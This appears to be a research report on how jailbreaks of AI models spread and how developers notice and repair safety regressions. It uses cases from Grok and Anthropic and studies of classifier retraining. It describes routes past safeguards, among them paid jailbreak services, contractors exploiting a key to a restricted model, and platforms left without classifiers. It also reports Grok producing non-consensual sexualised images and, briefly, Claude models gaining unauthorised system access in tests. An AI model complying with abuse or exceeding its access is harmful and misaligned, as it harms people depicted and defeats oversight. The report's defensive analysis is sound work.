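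Many people jailbreak models for fun. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes hobbyists who treated jailbreaking as a game, and PsyPost quotes a researcher who calls it "communal limit-testing". Much of the pleasure comes from showing others the result, so curious users tend to share discoveries quickly. Developers can read public posts too, which gives them a chance to act before a jailbreak spreads far, but they may not see results shared on closed Discord channels.

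The desire for status encourages people to publish even faster, because whoever posts first gets the credit. This may help explain how soon Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak of Fable 5 became public. A reputation can also be worth money later, as Trim evidently expected. An author may therefore release part of a collection as a free guide and keep the rest private, so blocking what the guide describes may leave the rest working.

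Some users object to the restrictions themselves. One person on a crime forum complained about OpenAI's "ethics cage", and others recommended models with fewer limits. People who share jailbreaks as a protest have good reason to spread them widely and to keep reposting them after developers patch them. But it is hard to tell how common this motive is, since a user who complains about censorship may just want a particular answer. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a related case in which "sovereign citizens", who reject the authority of the state, shared prompts on X and Telegram for getting the answers they wanted from chatbots.

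Another motive for jailbreaking is sexual content, which includes some of the most harmful uses. GNET identifies 4chan as a hub for advice on making sexual images of people without their consent. Dupont and colleagues excluded such discussions from their study, so their figures don't measure how common they are. People who want this material probably want to keep making it, so they have a reason to share working methods within the group and hide them from outsiders who might report them. A jailbreak of this kind could therefore spread quickly inside one community and be almost unknown elsewhere.

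Money gives people the strongest incentive to keep a jailbreak private. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI 2026* describes jailbreak services and similar tools that cost $50 to $200 a month on dark-web forums. A seller with 50 customers paying $100 a month would earn $5,000 a month for as long as the jailbreak worked. Publishing it would end that income, because customers could copy it for free and the developer would be more likely to block it.

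Sellers can spread the use of a jailbreak without revealing it. If customers send their requests through the seller's service, they get the answers but never see the prompt, so they can't pass it on. In the Bass model, this keeps copying low, but it also makes the jailbreak available to people who couldn't have used it themselves. The seller still has to advertise, which security firms can notice, and the developer may detect a sudden increase in similar requests through monitoring.

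A jailbreak can also pass between these groups. A hobbyist may post it for credit, a seller may package it, and a customer may figure out how it works and republish it. The first finder's motive therefore affects how soon a jailbreak becomes public more than how far it spreads.

### Does closing a forum slow the spread?

Closing a large public forum removes the easiest place for a newcomer to look for jailbreaks. It also removes the comments, which in JailbreakHub's sources often discussed whether a jailbreak worked. Because so many shared jailbreaks don't work, a casual user without those comments has to try more prompts before finding one that does, and many users will give up.

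Closing a source probably affects committed users less. They are more likely to have contacts elsewhere, and the larger groups of prompts in JailbreakHub appeared on an average of seven sources, so closing one would have left about six. The smaller groups appeared on only two and would have been easier to disrupt, but they also spread the least. Tensor Trust also suggests a smaller effect on committed users, since most reuse came from players who were already active.

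The main drawback of closing a forum is that developers and researchers lose a place to watch. Secrecy delayed the spread of the prompts that took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, a much larger forum, but it also hid them from anyone who was watching only Reddit during that time.

Whether closing a public forum is worthwhile depends on how much it slows a jailbreak's spread and how much longer the developer takes to notice. As an invented example, suppose a jailbreak on a public forum gains 200 users a day, and the developer notices after 2 days and fixes it 3 days later. It reaches 1,000 people. On private servers, it might gain only 50 users a day. If the developer then takes 20 days to notice and another 3 to fix it, it reaches 1,150 people, more than on the public forum despite spreading at a quarter of the rate. If the developer notices after 10 days instead, it reaches 650.

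The developer of a hosted model could catch a jailbreak that nobody has discussed in public by monitoring its own traffic. Police and security firms also join many criminal forums under false identities, so private groups aren't completely hidden. When a public forum closes, a developer with good monitoring and sources in these groups therefore loses less information than the developer of an open-weight model, which has no such traffic to monitor.

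Whether closing a public forum helps also depends on the kind of harm. Cutting off easy access could prevent much of the harm if the main concern is thousands of casual users making abusive images, even if a smaller group continues in private. If the concern is a few skilled people getting help with a serious attack, keeping the forum open as a warning may do more good than closing it to slow the spread. Reddit's ban most likely reduced casual copying. Without comparable counts from Reddit before the ban and from Discord afterwards, we can't tell by how much, or how much more now happens out of sight.

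## What happened when safeguards weakened in services already in use?

Some safety regressions can't stay hidden because the product publishes its own responses, unlike a jailbreak traded on a closed server, which can go unnoticed for months. Two such regressions occurred in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. Grok has an account on X and replies publicly when a user tags it in a post. At Anthropic, two weaknesses on platforms used by outside contractors involved only private conversations, and the company took weeks to learn of one and eleven months to end the other.

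### Grok's photo editing, December 2025 to January 2026

In late December 2025, X gave its users a button for editing any image on the site with Grok, including photos other people had posted. Musk announced the feature on 24 December, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that later studied it, dates the launch to 29 December. Users were soon using Grok to alter photos of people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in bikinis without their consent.

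In May 2025, the technology site 404 Media had already reported that users were asking Grok, in replies on X, to remove women's clothes from photos. The button made such requests easier, and users could now make them about any photo on the site.

Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times counted about 312,000 images from Grok's account in the nine days before that post and 4.4 million in the nine days after it. The Guardian, citing the research firm Peryton Intelligence, put the peak at almost 200,000 requests on 2 January. In the Bass model, the rise after Musk's post would be a sudden jump in p, the coefficient for outside influence.

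Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Estimate | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of about 20,000 images | Not estimated |
| Genevieve Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours on 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
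| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million | 273,000 |

The Times and CCDH each classified a sample of images and scaled the result up to Grok's total output. The Times got 41 percent and CCDH got 65 percent. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because CCDH's random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The definitions matter much more, since CCDH also counted men and children.

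CCDH didn't examine the requests behind the images, so its total includes pictures of invented people and pictures that users made of themselves. The total is therefore not a count of victims. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. It extrapolated that figure from about 100 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

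xAI restricted the feature in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December | Musk announces the editing feature |
| 31 December | Musk posts his own edited picture, and use rises sharply |
| 2 January | By this date, an xAI employee has acknowledged the complaints in public |
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can now get images by tagging Grok on X, but the edit button and the separate Grok app stay open to others |
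| 14 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it will block such images in countries where they are illegal |

By 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The new restrictions still left gaps. In early February, Reuters reported that its reporters had tested Grok by asking it to sexualise photos of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person in the photo didn't consent. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests.

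The company therefore knew about the problem within nine days of the announcement, but took another week to impose its first limit and twelve days to announce a block. At the Times's average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, Grok made about 1.4 million of the 1.8 million after xAI had acknowledged the complaints, between 2 and 8 January. Most of the harm came from acting late on a problem the company could see on its own website, rather than from noticing it late, as in the invented example of the four delays.

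xAI could have switched the feature off while it worked on a better fix. It had done almost exactly that with Grok's replies six months earlier.

### Grok's old instructions, July 2025

The July failure lasted 16 hours, according to the explanation xAI published on 12 July 2025. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company changed some of the code that prepares posts for Grok's account on X. The change accidentally brought back instructions xAI had stopped using, which were for Grok to be blunt, not to worry about causing offence and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The underlying model stayed the same.

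Users got extreme replies by tagging Grok in conversations that already contained extreme views, which it then tended to echo. On 8 July it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic insults. People had been provoking Grok for fun long before this, so they didn't need to know about the change to find its effects. They could see each other's successes in public and try for something worse. Musk said afterwards that Grok had been too eager to please its users and too easy to manipulate.

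xAI says that its staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating. Much of the delay before then fell at night in California. That afternoon the company switched off Grok's replies on X, and it later removed the old code. It didn't say how many replies the fault had affected, so the peak scale is unknown.

Many journalists first blamed a different change, a line that xAI added to Grok's published system prompt on 6 July and deleted on 8 July. The line encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI later blamed the old instructions, which it says it identified by removing parts of the prompt and testing the effect. Outsiders can't repeat those tests without the exact set-up that was live that night. The two explanations could both be true, since both sets of instructions would have pushed Grok in the same direction.

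This change brought back something the developer had already removed, as the iPhone update had when it restored a repaired flaw. Hobbyists took 27 days to publish a jailbreak that used the iPhone flaw, while Grok's users took less than a day, probably because they didn't have to build or test anything.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic disclosed two failures on its human feedback platforms in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. Contractors use these platforms to talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers, and the company uses the ratings in training.

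In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Those classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the human feedback platforms until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

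The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no record of requests that the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic couldn't have found the gap by reading its alerts, because there weren't any, and the lack of alerts could also have meant that nobody was making dangerous requests.

These contractor platforms had never had the protection, so comparing their answers from one month to the next would have shown no change. A tester would have had to compare two routes to the same model, such as the public app and a contractor platform. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering blog's commentary on the disclosures, recommends regularly sending known bad requests through a filter to check that it still works. Such a check could have revealed the gap in May 2025, but only if someone had thought to include the contractor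 platforms.

Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the gap was open, and now acknowledges it hadn't considered that such risks could arise on the platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the biological and chemical risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The company believes someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, and that working as a red teamer would have given them the access they needed.

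### Could the later search have missed an abuser?

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent on the platforms during those months. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

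This is good evidence against widespread, open misuse, because the search covered every contractor and red-teaming showed that Sonnet 5 could recognise at least some dangerous requests. It is much weaker evidence that none of the 50,000 people misused their access.

Suppose that Sonnet 5 catches 80 percent of harmful conversations. If its mistakes were independent, it would miss all five of an abuser's conversations only about 0.03 percent of the time. But an abuser who disguises every request in the same way may escape every time or be caught every time. If Sonnet 5 fails to recognise the disguises of one in five such abusers, each has a 20 percent chance of escaping notice, no matter how many messages they send. Anthropic could estimate the real rate by having people write test conversations designed to avoid detection and hiding them among genuine ones.

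The red-teaming transcripts are a particular weakness. Red teaming would be ideal cover for someone who actually wanted the answers. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been obvious misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed them all about one time in 20. Reading every transcript might not settle it, because a genuine test and an attempt at misuse can contain the same words. It would help more to check who sent the requests and whether they matched the assigned exercise.

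The search also could not have covered anything that Anthropic had already deleted or anything a contractor did elsewhere with the answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, describes the search as a review of retained transcripts.

Anthropic's argument that the risk was low also rests on how people used the platforms. Most conversations were short, and the company still assumes, as in its 2025 plan, that serious help takes weeks of sustained use. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages 2,660 each, or about eight a day for eleven months. Many contractors therefore used the platforms more than enough to complete a long project, even if they split it into short conversations, so a person's whole history is more relevant than the length of each conversation.

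The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that an abuser would always need sustained help. Someone who can already do most of the work might be stuck on a single problem that one answer could solve. This is plausible, but such a person would be rarer than a beginner who needs help with everything, and would still need the model to answer. Although the classifiers were missing, the models' trained refusals presumably still applied in most of these conversations. A determined contractor could still have tried to get past those refusals with no classifier monitoring the conversation.

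After the search, large-scale misuse seems very unlikely, and misuse by a single careful person seems fairly unlikely. The second judgment depends much more on how few people want to build biological weapons than on the search.

### The contractors' API key

In the other Anthropic case, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work.

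The route was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the access within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day. Nobody reached customer data or took the model's weights (the files needed to run a copy of it).

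Ninety minutes is a very fast response, but it was less than half a percent of the time that Mythos Preview was exposed, so even an instant repair would have barely shortened the contractors' access. The length of the exposure depended almost entirely on when somebody outside the company reported it.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also reviewed the logs of this access and judged the risk low. He thinks biological misuse is unlikely here and would worry more that someone had collected Mythos Preview's answers to train another model. A few contractors could have had a commercial reason to do that, even if none wanted to hurt anyone.

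Press reports from the same month may describe the same episode. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 22 April that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

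The timing and the access through a vendor match Anthropic's later disclosure, but the method seems different. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included an Anthropic contractor and guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. The disclosure describes a flaw that gave contractors a key. The two accounts could describe one incident, since finding a model and getting permission to use it are separate steps, or two incidents that happened close together.

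If it was one incident, abuse of the new model began on its first day, and the group kept it secret for about two weeks before someone told a journalist. The members reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. They had rare access that they wanted to keep, and they would have been more likely to lose it if they had told more people.

### Why some weaknesses come to light sooner

The cases differ in who could see the weakness, how many people had a reason to use it, whether the results were public and how easily others could copy them.

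| | Grok's photo editing | Grok's old instructions | Missing classifiers | API key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see it | Anyone on X | Anyone on X | A contractor who sent a dangerous biology request and knew it should have been blocked | A few contractors |
| Who had a motive | Many people | Many people, including those who only wanted to provoke it | Very few people | Anyone who wanted a restricted model |
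| Were the results public? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How easy was it to copy? | Very easy | Very easy | Easy, but only on these platforms | Easy for anyone given the key |
| First known abuse | Within days | Within hours | None found | Within weeks, possibly on the first day of Mythos Preview |
| Developer notices | Within 9 days | The next morning | After about 11 months | After several weeks |
| Repair | First limit after 16 days, block announced after 21 | Replies off after 16 hours | Classifiers running in April 2026 | Contained 90 minutes after notice |

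The delays for Grok's photo editing run from Musk's announcement. If the clock starts at CCDH's launch date instead, each is five days shorter.

How soon a developer notices a regression seems to depend mostly on whether the results are public. In both Grok cases, anyone, including journalists and the people in the photos, could see what the chatbot had produced. Victims and onlookers had strong reasons to complain, so complaints reached xAI quickly. In the Anthropic cases, a successful abuser would have been the only person outside the company to see the answer.

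Whether abusers find a weakness quickly depends more on motive than on how many people can see it. Very few people could see the API key flaw, and the results were private, yet contractors found it, probably because a key to a restricted model is useful for almost anything. The missing classifiers mattered only to people who wanted dangerous biological information, so a contractor could have sent thousands of ordinary requests without noticing the classifiers' absence.

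Even the contractors who asked dangerous questions may not have realised that a safeguard was missing. The red teamers behind the 378 flagged transcripts asked for harmful biological content, and no classifier stopped them. But people who test a model for its developer often work with some protections switched off, so unless these red teamers had been told to expect a block, they had no reason to report its absence.

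Ease of copying had little effect in the Anthropic cases because outsiders had no access to the places where each weakness existed. A contractor could in principle have told thousands of colleagues that the classifiers were off, but an outsider who heard this couldn't have used it without first being hired. On X, by contrast, anyone who saw an edited photo could immediately make one.

Four cases can't separate these influences properly, especially since the two Grok cases match on every factor in the table that could affect discovery. The speed of repair doesn't follow the same pattern. The weakness in Grok's photo editing was highly visible, but xAI took much longer to restrict it than to fix its July mistake. Restricting photo editing meant taking away something that many users wanted and Musk had promoted, while no one at xAI would have wanted Grok to keep praising Hitler. Anthropic also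 had no reason to preserve the access that contractors gained by misusing a key, so it could close that route at once.

### Does the classifier gap show that some weaknesses go unfound?

The missing classifiers show that developers don't always hear about a weakness quickly. About 50,000 people used the unprotected platforms for eleven months, and the company's own risk report missed the problem during that time. Even a large number of users may not discover that a safeguard is missing if they have no reason to test it.

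The case is weaker evidence against the belief that abusers find every weakness quickly. If the search missed someone, an abuser may have found the gap in the first week and stayed quiet. Even if the search missed nobody, it may be that no one on the platforms wanted this kind of help. If one person in 100,000 would seek it, a random group of 50,000 would have a 61 percent chance of containing no such person, in which case we would learn nothing about how hard the gap was to find. If the rate were one in 10,000, that chance would be less than 1 percent, and the clean result would suggest that would-be abusers had failed to notice the gap.

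Nobody knows the true rate, and contractors aren't a random group. They wanted paid work, and their employers knew who they were, which probably discouraged some kinds of misuse. But a serious abuser could have applied for the job to get the access. The gap therefore shows that a weakness can go a long time without known abuse, but it doesn't show that the weakness would have gone unused if the same classifiers had failed on the public app. Far more people would have tested it there, including hobbyists who wanted to publish the result.

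Slow discovery is also little reassurance when a single skilled person could do great harm through an unprotected route. Given the classifier gap, Mowshowitz would think it quite likely that someone claiming to have got past Anthropic's classifiers had found a route where they weren't running, rather than a jailbreak that defeated them.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had failed unnoticed for several generations of models. Although those filters protected training rather than a public service, they failed in the same way, with no user in a position to complain.

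The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about gaps in its own safeguards. Other companies may have had fewer gaps, or may not have looked for them as carefully.

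## How quickly do developers notice and repair a weakness?

Developers can now retrain a safety classifier against a new jailbreak in about a day, as one security firm did repeatedly in 2026. But retraining can't start until staff have examples of the attack, and developers seldom publish how long it took to get them. Anthropic has said that some of its repairs took longer than it had hoped, but it didn't say how many days they took.

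### How a developer finds out

Only testing before release can find a weakness before any user does. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how developers attack their own models and invite outsiders to do the same, including the British AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. But testing always stops at some point, so it can miss weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a new generation of Anthropic's classifiers and found no universal jailbreak for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If people find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, that rate could still be as high as one every 570 hours or so (the 95 percent upper limit). At that rate, 100 outsiders who each spent ten hours a month attacking the classifiers would find almost two a month.

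Automation can speed up the search for weaknesses. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with participants in its bounties between April and September. Both tried to get answers to eight biology questions past three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker did better than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The gap in effort is probably smaller, since participants don't work around the clock.

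Tests also miss any access route that nobody thinks to include. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic said it regularly sent identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each, but by the time of the report, the classifiers had been off on its contractor platforms for nine months.

Live classifiers check every request on the routes where they run, but they have to be fast and use little compute. Anthropic's newer system screens all traffic with a very lightweight check of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1 percent to the compute required, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers triggers no alert, although the user's earlier failed attempts may have.

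Reviewing logs later can catch what the live classifiers miss, but by February 2026 Anthropic had given the reviews in its May 2025 plan less priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". It has since returned to reviewing logs, at least for cyberattacks. According to ai.rud.is, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, and it had to look across many requests to catch several attacks made through stolen accounts or keys. It also aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human help.

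Logs are useful only if someone examines the right part of them. Anthropic reviews between 0.02 and 100 percent of its internal traffic, depending on the type. Reviewers who sample 0.2 percent of exchanges at random have an 18 percent chance of seeing any part of a project that spans 100 exchanges. Detection can be slow even when records exist. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and the earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Those cases involved models acting on their own, not abusive users, but unread records are a problem in both situations.

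Developers who monitor forums can find jailbreaks that every classifier has missed. Anthropic pays outside firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked API keys. By February 2026 these firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may not have gained access to the right ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that automatically searches for new jailbreak research and records a summary of each method. This defence can find only published attacks.

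Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a web form, an email address and a bounty program as ways for outsiders to report weaknesses. Government testers also report weaknesses, some of them found after a model's release. Mowshowitz wrote in August 2026 that he thought AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other routes. However, AISI's testers have inside information, and he wrote this before Anthropic published its results on automated attacks. All these reports depend on somebody wanting the developer to know. An abuser who keeps a working jailbreak private can avoid both forum monitoring and outside reports. If the jailbreak also gets past the live classifiers, the developer has to find it in the logs or discover it independently in a test.

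### The possible repairs, from fastest to slowest

| Repair | How fast it can be | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts or keys | Minutes to hours; Anthropic cut off the contractors' stolen key in 90 minutes | Other people can still use the weakness |
| Roll back an update or switch off a feature | Hours; xAI switched off Grok's replies 16 hours after the faulty change | Users lose the update or feature, and an original weakness remains |
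| Change the system prompt or a classifier's threshold | Potentially hours, since the model stays the same | May block many harmless requests |
| Retrain a classifier | 16 to 24 hours in the fastest documented case | New variants may still get through |
| Retrain the model | Usually much longer, because training and testing it again is expensive | The update may weaken something else |

Piet and colleagues note that for this reason a deployed model's trained refusals often lag the latest jailbreaks by months or more. A separate classifier is much smaller than the model, so a developer can update it far more often.

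Developers can combine these repairs, for example by suspending an account on the first day and retraining a classifier by the third. Anthropic's choice depends on how widely known and effective the jailbreak is, and on the repair's cost and effect on legitimate users. Anthropic can therefore take longer to address a private jailbreak that gives poor answers than an effective one posted on a public forum.

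Testing before release also slows repairs. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty to check that a significant change to its classifiers is robust before deploying it. Some weaknesses need more than retraining. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a narrow fix would have left them open to similar attacks.

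### How fast a fixed classifier goes out of date

*JailbreaksOverTime* is the most detailed study of what happens when a developer doesn't update a classifier. Piet and colleagues wanted to test classifiers on real requests in the order they arrived, but privacy rules prevent companies from sharing such data, so they built a substitute dataset covering February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on shared prompts. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site and extracted 76 different jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten at random. Half the draws favoured jailbreaks with many votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced users. Another 900 jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, after the relabelling. The researchers paired nearly all the jailbreaks with different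 harmful requests and added 19,650 harmless prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot during the same period.

When a classifier was trained on the first month's data and left unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over the next nine months.

The researchers retrained a second classifier every week on its own judgments to keep it up to date. It labelled the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were correct. For comparison, they retrained a classifier every week with the true labels, which would require people to check every prompt.

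| Classifier | Jailbreaks caught, with 1% of harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks caught, with 0.1% of harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Retraining the classifier on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on labels made entirely by people. In the last month, the retrained classifier caught 99.7 percent at the stricter setting, while the one that was never retrained had fallen to 94.5 percent. Retraining once a month worked just as well.

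The table also shows that changing a threshold is a poor substitute for retraining. A developer could raise the fixed classifier's catch rate from 95.8 to 98.0 percent by blocking ten times as many harmless prompts, but it would still miss more jailbreaks than the retrained classifier. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the change would wrongly block 9,000 more of them.

However, self-training can reinforce a classifier's mistakes if the first version makes too many. When the researchers used only one week of human labels, the self-trained classifier caught 97.5 percent of jailbreaks at the looser setting, slightly fewer than a classifier they never retrained.

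The self-trained classifier also did poorly on attacks unlike any it had seen. The researchers tested it on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak, and among those that produced harmful answers, it caught 10 percent of one kind and 14 percent of the other. A second system caught 51 and 79 percent. When a model gave a harmful answer, this system combined the suspected jailbreak with other forbidden requests and checked whether the model answered those too. It missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the self-trained classifier did, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new threats.

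The good results for weekly retraining probably overstate what a developer would achieve against determined attackers. The 76 JailbreakChat prompts appear about 39 times each on average, so a classifier that recognised one early could easily catch it many times later. The researchers also dated each of these jailbreaks from the day its votes peaked, which leaves out its early spread, and they assumed that attackers don't adapt to the classifier. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed defences against automated attackers that revise their prompts after each failure, and the attackers defeated both.

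### Repair from a few examples

Self-training can be slow to pick up a new kind of jailbreak. Developers can also find a few examples and train against them immediately. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced this as an alternative to building an unbreakable defence, because attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release.

Peng and colleagues tested a method that starts with one successful example of a jailbreak. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on it for other harmful requests. They compared five ways of using these variations against six types of jailbreak on three models. The best one used the variations, together with harmless prompts, to retrain the classifier that reads users' requests. The retrained classifier cut attack success more than 240-fold on new attempts of the same type and more than 15-fold on altered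 versions it had not seen.

Most of the improvement came from the variations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12 percent of attacks, familiar and altered combined, still succeeded. Adding 1,000 variations of each example reduced that to about 1.3 percent, with only a slight rise in refusals of harmless requests.

A 15-fold reduction in a jailbreak's success rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a jailbreak worked half the time before the repair, and its altered versions now work one time in 30. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have a 49 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker therefore needs 20 attempts to get about the same chance that one attempt gave before the repair, and the extra attempts give the developer more chances to notice and suspend the account.

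Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a repair needs rather than how long it takes. They assumed the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and acknowledged that the approach may be inadequate if a single answer can do great harm.

Later work has mostly tried to automate the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated one classifier against ten types of attack in turn and found that it largely kept its defenses against the earlier ones. The best timing data come from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system in use at Sangfor, a Chinese security firm that sells a safety classifier to other companies.

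At Sangfor, staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours and check them in another three. Retraining the classifier takes six more hours, for a total of 16, or about 24 if it needs a second round of training. Staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat.

From April to June 2026, the firm faced 15 new threats, and the system dealt with 14. It failed twice on the other one, which then went to human staff. Besides making each repair faster, automation shortened the queue. The old process could handle at most four threats a month, so it would have left about half of the 15 waiting after two months.

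The repairs didn't always block more harmless requests. For one jailbreak technique, the old classifier caught 97 percent of harmful requests but also blocked 67 percent of harmless ones written in the same style, apparently because the style was unfamiliar. Retraining on better examples cut those false alarms to 1.7 percent without letting more harmful requests through.

These figures show how fast a well-prepared company can make a repair, but not how long its customers were exposed. The 16 hours start when staff begin confirming the threat and exclude the review before release. The company learned of some threats only because a customer complained. One bank, for example, noticed that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues include Sangfor employees. Many of the threats were less serious than the weapons and cyberattacks that worry the large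 developers, and the system handles only single requests and exchanges, not long conversations.

### Anthropic's repair record

Anthropic's February 2026 report gives the most direct evidence on how often a serious jailbreak is available. It covers universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and leave the model's abilities largely intact.

When Anthropic introduced these classifiers in May 2025, it expected that such a jailbreak would be publicly known on at most 10% to 20% of days. That share depends on how often people publish new jailbreaks and how long each one keeps working. With one new jailbreak a month, the share would be about 10% if each took three days to repair and about 33% if each took ten.

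By February 2026, Anthropic had found no publicly known universal jailbreaks, which was much better than it had forecast. But it counted a jailbreak as publicly known only if people could readily find it by searching the internet for terms such as "jailbreak", so one that circulated on a closed Discord server would not count.

Anthropic's record on private jailbreaks is worse, because these repairs took longer than it had hoped. Bounty participants and outside testers had reported several, and Anthropic had repaired all but the most recent. The delays didn't affect the forecast because nobody had published the jailbreaks, but they would matter if an abuser had found the same weaknesses. Anthropic thinks many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping flaws, so repairing one may also block others it doesn't know about. Most also seemed to make the model's answers worse, although Anthropic had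 done only limited testing.

The forecast also treats a period without working classifiers as somewhat worse than a public jailbreak. Anthropic expected such periods to be rare, but one on its contractor platforms had already lasted for most of the time the report covers. The report predates the viral jailbreak of Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic later brought the model back with new safeguards.

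The closest evidence for other developers, from the cases described earlier, is less comparable. xAI's repair times are for a faulty set of instructions and a badly protected feature, neither of which required a defence against a new jailbreak. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6 before launch, when no public users were exposed.

### Compared with a software patch

A repair to a hosted model reaches every user at once, unlike a software patch, but it is less exact. A patch usually fixes a specific error in the code, and the developer can often confirm that the old exploit no longer works. A jailbreak belongs to a large family of prompts that nobody can list in full. Retraining lowers the success rate across the family without reducing it to zero, and its effect on a new variant depends on how much that variant differs from earlier ones. A stricter classifier may also refuse more harmless requests, which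 gives developers a reason not to make the strongest possible repair.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall their copies and has no accounts to suspend. People who run the model themselves can also remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a better-protected version, and companies that offer the model to the public can protect their services by adopting it or adding their own classifier. Reminders and automatic updates help with ordinary software because most people who delay an update would be safer with it, but the abusers whose private copies most need a repair have no reason to install it.

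## Does disclosing a weakness speed up repair or abuse?

Publishing a software flaw seems to lead vendors to patch it sooner and attackers to use it sooner. Which effect matters more depends on whether attackers already knew about the flaw and whether the people at risk can protect themselves. There is little systematic evidence for AI models, but one well-documented case shows how much can depend on whom the finder tells. A report about Anthropic's Fable 5 reached the US government two days after the model's release, and the model was offline a day later.

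### Three ways to handle a software flaw

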